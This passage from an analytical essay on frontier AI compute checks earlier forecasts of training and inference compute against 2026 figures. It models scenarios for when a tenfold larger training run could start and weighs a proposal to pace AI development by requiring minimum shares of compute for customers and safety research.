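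According to The AI Corner, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects training to take a growing share of the leading developers' compute, which he says has historically been split about 60% for training and 40% for inference. He argues that when inference earns $60 million or $70 million per megawatt, a company will put the profit into building more capable AI instead of paying it to shareholders. Patel admits that few others share this view, but Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 fit it well.

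OpenAI's own plan also put most of its compute spending into training. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company expected training to cost nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. The article puts cumulative cash burn by 2030 at $665 billion, but describes this as the money needed to train and run models. If that figure is the total cost of both, training accounts for about two thirds of it. Training would account for 73% of the lower total in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. OpenAI made these projections before its revenue fell behind plan.

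### Dean's forecast after twenty months

Enough time has passed to check the early part of Dean's forecast. This table's average for OpenAI's fleet assumes steady growth between Epoch AI's year-end estimates.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | What is known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold |
| Leading company's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | about 0.9 million at OpenAI |
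| Leading company's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33 billion at Anthropic in nine months |
| Customers' share of compute | 30% in 2025, 28% in 2026 | about half at OpenAI in 2025, at most 27% at Anthropic in early 2026 |
| First run of 10²⁷ operations ends | May 2025 | perhaps by February 2026 |

Dean's forecast was accurate about total compute and revenue but less accurate about how companies use their compute. Dean assumed that training runs took 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and research experiments 4%, while Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about 7% of the company's compute spending.

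Dean probably expected large runs too early because the forecast gave a single model too much of a company's compute. For the run due to end in February 2026, Dean multiplied 18 million H100-equivalents by the leading company's 9% share, then by the 40% of its compute assumed to go to the run. The result is about 650,000 H100-equivalents training one model for eight months, enough for 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Real companies divide their training compute among several models and many trial runs. If compute grows fourfold a year, a company that gives 7% of its compute to a run reaches any given size 15 months later than one that gives 40%. A run of 10²⁷ operations seems to have come about nine months later than Dean forecast, if the guesses about the size of Claude Mythos are right.

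Dean also expected the leading company to do no large pretraining runs in 2027 and to keep improving the model it had pretrained in 2026. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January 2027, which already contradicts this forecast. Pretraining at OpenAI also improved faster in 2026, when Dean expected pretraining's share of training compute to shrink.

### When the leaders run out of other people's chips

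All these forecasts depend on compute continuing to grow quickly. Epoch AI argues that the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry's total only until they use most of it. In its illustration, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years.

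| Year | World's compute | Two leaders | Leaders' share | Everyone else's growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

In the sixth year, the two leaders would need more compute than the world has. They would have trouble getting enough before then, because everyone else's compute would grow by less than a third in the fifth year. Cloud companies' other customers and the owners of recommendation systems would presumably bid hard to keep their chips.

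The limit could arrive sooner if the world's total computing capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year while the two leaders still quadruple theirs. Quarterly additions have recently grown at that 2.5-fold rate in Epoch AI's data. The two leaders' share would then double in 18 months and reach 80% in three years. The time is also shorter if all five leading developers are counted. If they start with 35% to 50% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 and grow a third faster than the world, they would use all of it between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

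Once the leading developers hold nearly all AI chips, one of them can grow faster than the industry only by taking chips from another. Slower growth means a longer wait for each increase in the size of training runs. If the largest run takes a constant fraction of a company's compute, a tenfold increase takes 20 months when compute grows fourfold a year, 25 months at threefold and 30 months at 2.5-fold. A company could shorten the wait by giving one run a larger fraction of its compute or letting it last longer, but it can't keep increasing either indefinitely.

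Once a developer's share of the world's compute stops rising, its own compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does too. Epoch AI expects yearly investment in AI to reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and says it would then have to more than double each year. But if chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, as Epoch AI assumes, investment would have to triple each year, to $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. $1 trillion is already almost 1% of the world's yearly output. Epoch AI therefore thinks growth must slow unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, though it doesn't expect progress to stop, since even flat spending keeps adding better chips.

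Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the power capacity of the world's AI data centers will rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, while yearly growth slows from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold. The main limit is the supply of EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. About 700 should exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could have made chips for 390 to 430 GW since 2026, only slightly more than the forecast. At 1.25-fold growth, a tenfold increase in power takes ten years. If computing per watt also grows 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes about four years.

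Long construction times could slow growth even if factories keep up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

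### Three scenarios for a run ten times larger

This example assumes that a leading developer has 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which is what OpenAI would have if its fleet quadrupled again. The developer uses 60% of them, or 4.2 million, for research, which covers training and experiments. Its largest run uses a fifth of that research compute for 100 days. Each H100-equivalent is rated at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and the run achieves a third of that speed, for a total of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. The example estimates when the company can start a run ten times larger that lasts as long and uses the same fraction of research compute. The growth rates and shares are assumptions chosen to fit the record so far.

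| Scenario | Growth in the company's compute | Training share, with experiments | Total compute at the start of the larger run | Start of the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand keeps outrunning supply | 3-fold a year | falls from 60% to 40% | 105 million H100-equivalents | June 2029 |
| Supply catches up | 4-fold a year | stays at 60% | 70 million H100-equivalents | August 2028 |
| Demand falls | 3-fold in 2027, then 1.4-fold a year | rises from 60% to 75% | 56 million H100-equivalents | late 2030 |

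In the first scenario, the company moves chips from research to serving customers and can't buy enough new ones to replace them. It starts the larger run about ten months later than in the second scenario. Slower growth accounts for five of those months and the lower training share for a little over four. If the company protected research as Anthropic did in early 2026, the delay would be only five months.

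The second scenario depends on new factories and power connections being ready on time. The fall in chip rents in November 2026 is weak evidence for it. The company's fleet would still have to grow faster than the world's compute, so by 2028 it would have used up some of the room for growth that Epoch AI describes.

If demand falls, research gets its largest share of compute, but the training run comes latest. The company's compute still triples in 2027 because it has already ordered the chips. (Anthropic's commitments for the year from October 2026 are about three times what it spent on compute in the previous year.) After that, spending stays flat, and compute grows only because each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, the rate Dean assumes. The larger research share brings the run forward by about eight months, far too little to make up for the slower growth.

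A fall in funding could delay the larger run even more if the company moves chips from research to serving customers to raise cash. With a training share of 40% and the same slow growth, the run starts in autumn 2032.

The dates also depend on data center capacity. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The larger run would use 8.4 million H100-equivalents at once. That would take about 7 GW with GB200s, and 3.5 GW even with chips twice as efficient. The largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned data centers will have under 2.3 GW for its computers in May 2028, so a company in the second scenario would probably have to link several sites or accept a longer run.

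### Moving compute to customers on purpose

Some researchers want governments to lower the share of compute that goes to AI development. AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to pace development. The paper proposes requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to other uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause, and the group suggests this as a stopgap because it would be simple to enforce.

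Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check how companies used their compute. A company could cheat by selling compute to a customer who used it to generate training data and sold the data back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use. Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also makes models more capable. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results, with some exceptions, so that anything useful would also help their competitors. It would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. Gan cites Anthropic's figure that safety used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, or roughly 4% of all its compute, so a 25% minimum would be a large change.

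Under the delay formula, cutting capability research from 60% of compute to 5% would delay a training run of any given size by roughly 21 months at fourfold annual growth and nearly three years at 2.5-fold. AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute to capability research would. That makes the effective share 10% and cuts the delay to roughly 15 months at fourfold growth, or two years at 2.5-fold.

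Under the group's own assumptions, these delays are too long for the US to undertake alone. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development stopped, and it concludes that the US could gain a year or so at most by acting alone. Its wider plan, described in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A fixed minimum share couldn't achieve that by itself. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a ten-year delay would require cutting the training share by a factor of about 9,500, which is effectively a ban.

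In the long run, AI Futures Project would rather limit the risk each company may create than keep shares constant. It thinks constant shares add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least valuable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional version. Governments would first set thresholds specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies crossed them, incentives would move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or making research safer.

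Gan objects that such proposals assume customers can use the compute. Raising the share of Anthropic's compute that serves customers from 27% to 70% would immediately give them 2.6 times as much. If a 1% price cut raised demand by 1.1%, roughly in line with the evidence Gan cites, prices would have to fall by 58% to sell all of it, and revenue would rise by only 9%. The company might lose nothing, since it has already paid for the chips, but it would have little reason to order more.

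If customers can't use the extra compute at any price, the rule leaves chips idle. Suppose customers can use only 45% of a company's compute and the rule requires that they get 70% of whatever is in use. The company can then run at most 64% of its chips, 45% for customers and 19% for all research, and must leave the other 36% idle. Some of the freed chips may also be unsuitable for customers. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Gan, warns that the company may end up with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

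The strength of this objection depends on when a government acts. In spring 2026, when Anthropic was rationing subscribers' usage and there was a large backlog of demand, customers could probably have used a good deal of the compute that went to research. They could use less after a slump. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be right once AI can replace all of a company's software engineers, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. By then, AI might be so useful that customers want nearly any amount of it, or companies might have built far more computing capacity than they can sell.

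A minimum share would also leave the chips in place. A company that had limited capability research to 5% of a growing fleet for two years could return it to 60% within days of the rule ending, at least on chips suited to training. AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for longer international agreements, where research capacity left unused for years could make development very fast if the agreement collapsed.
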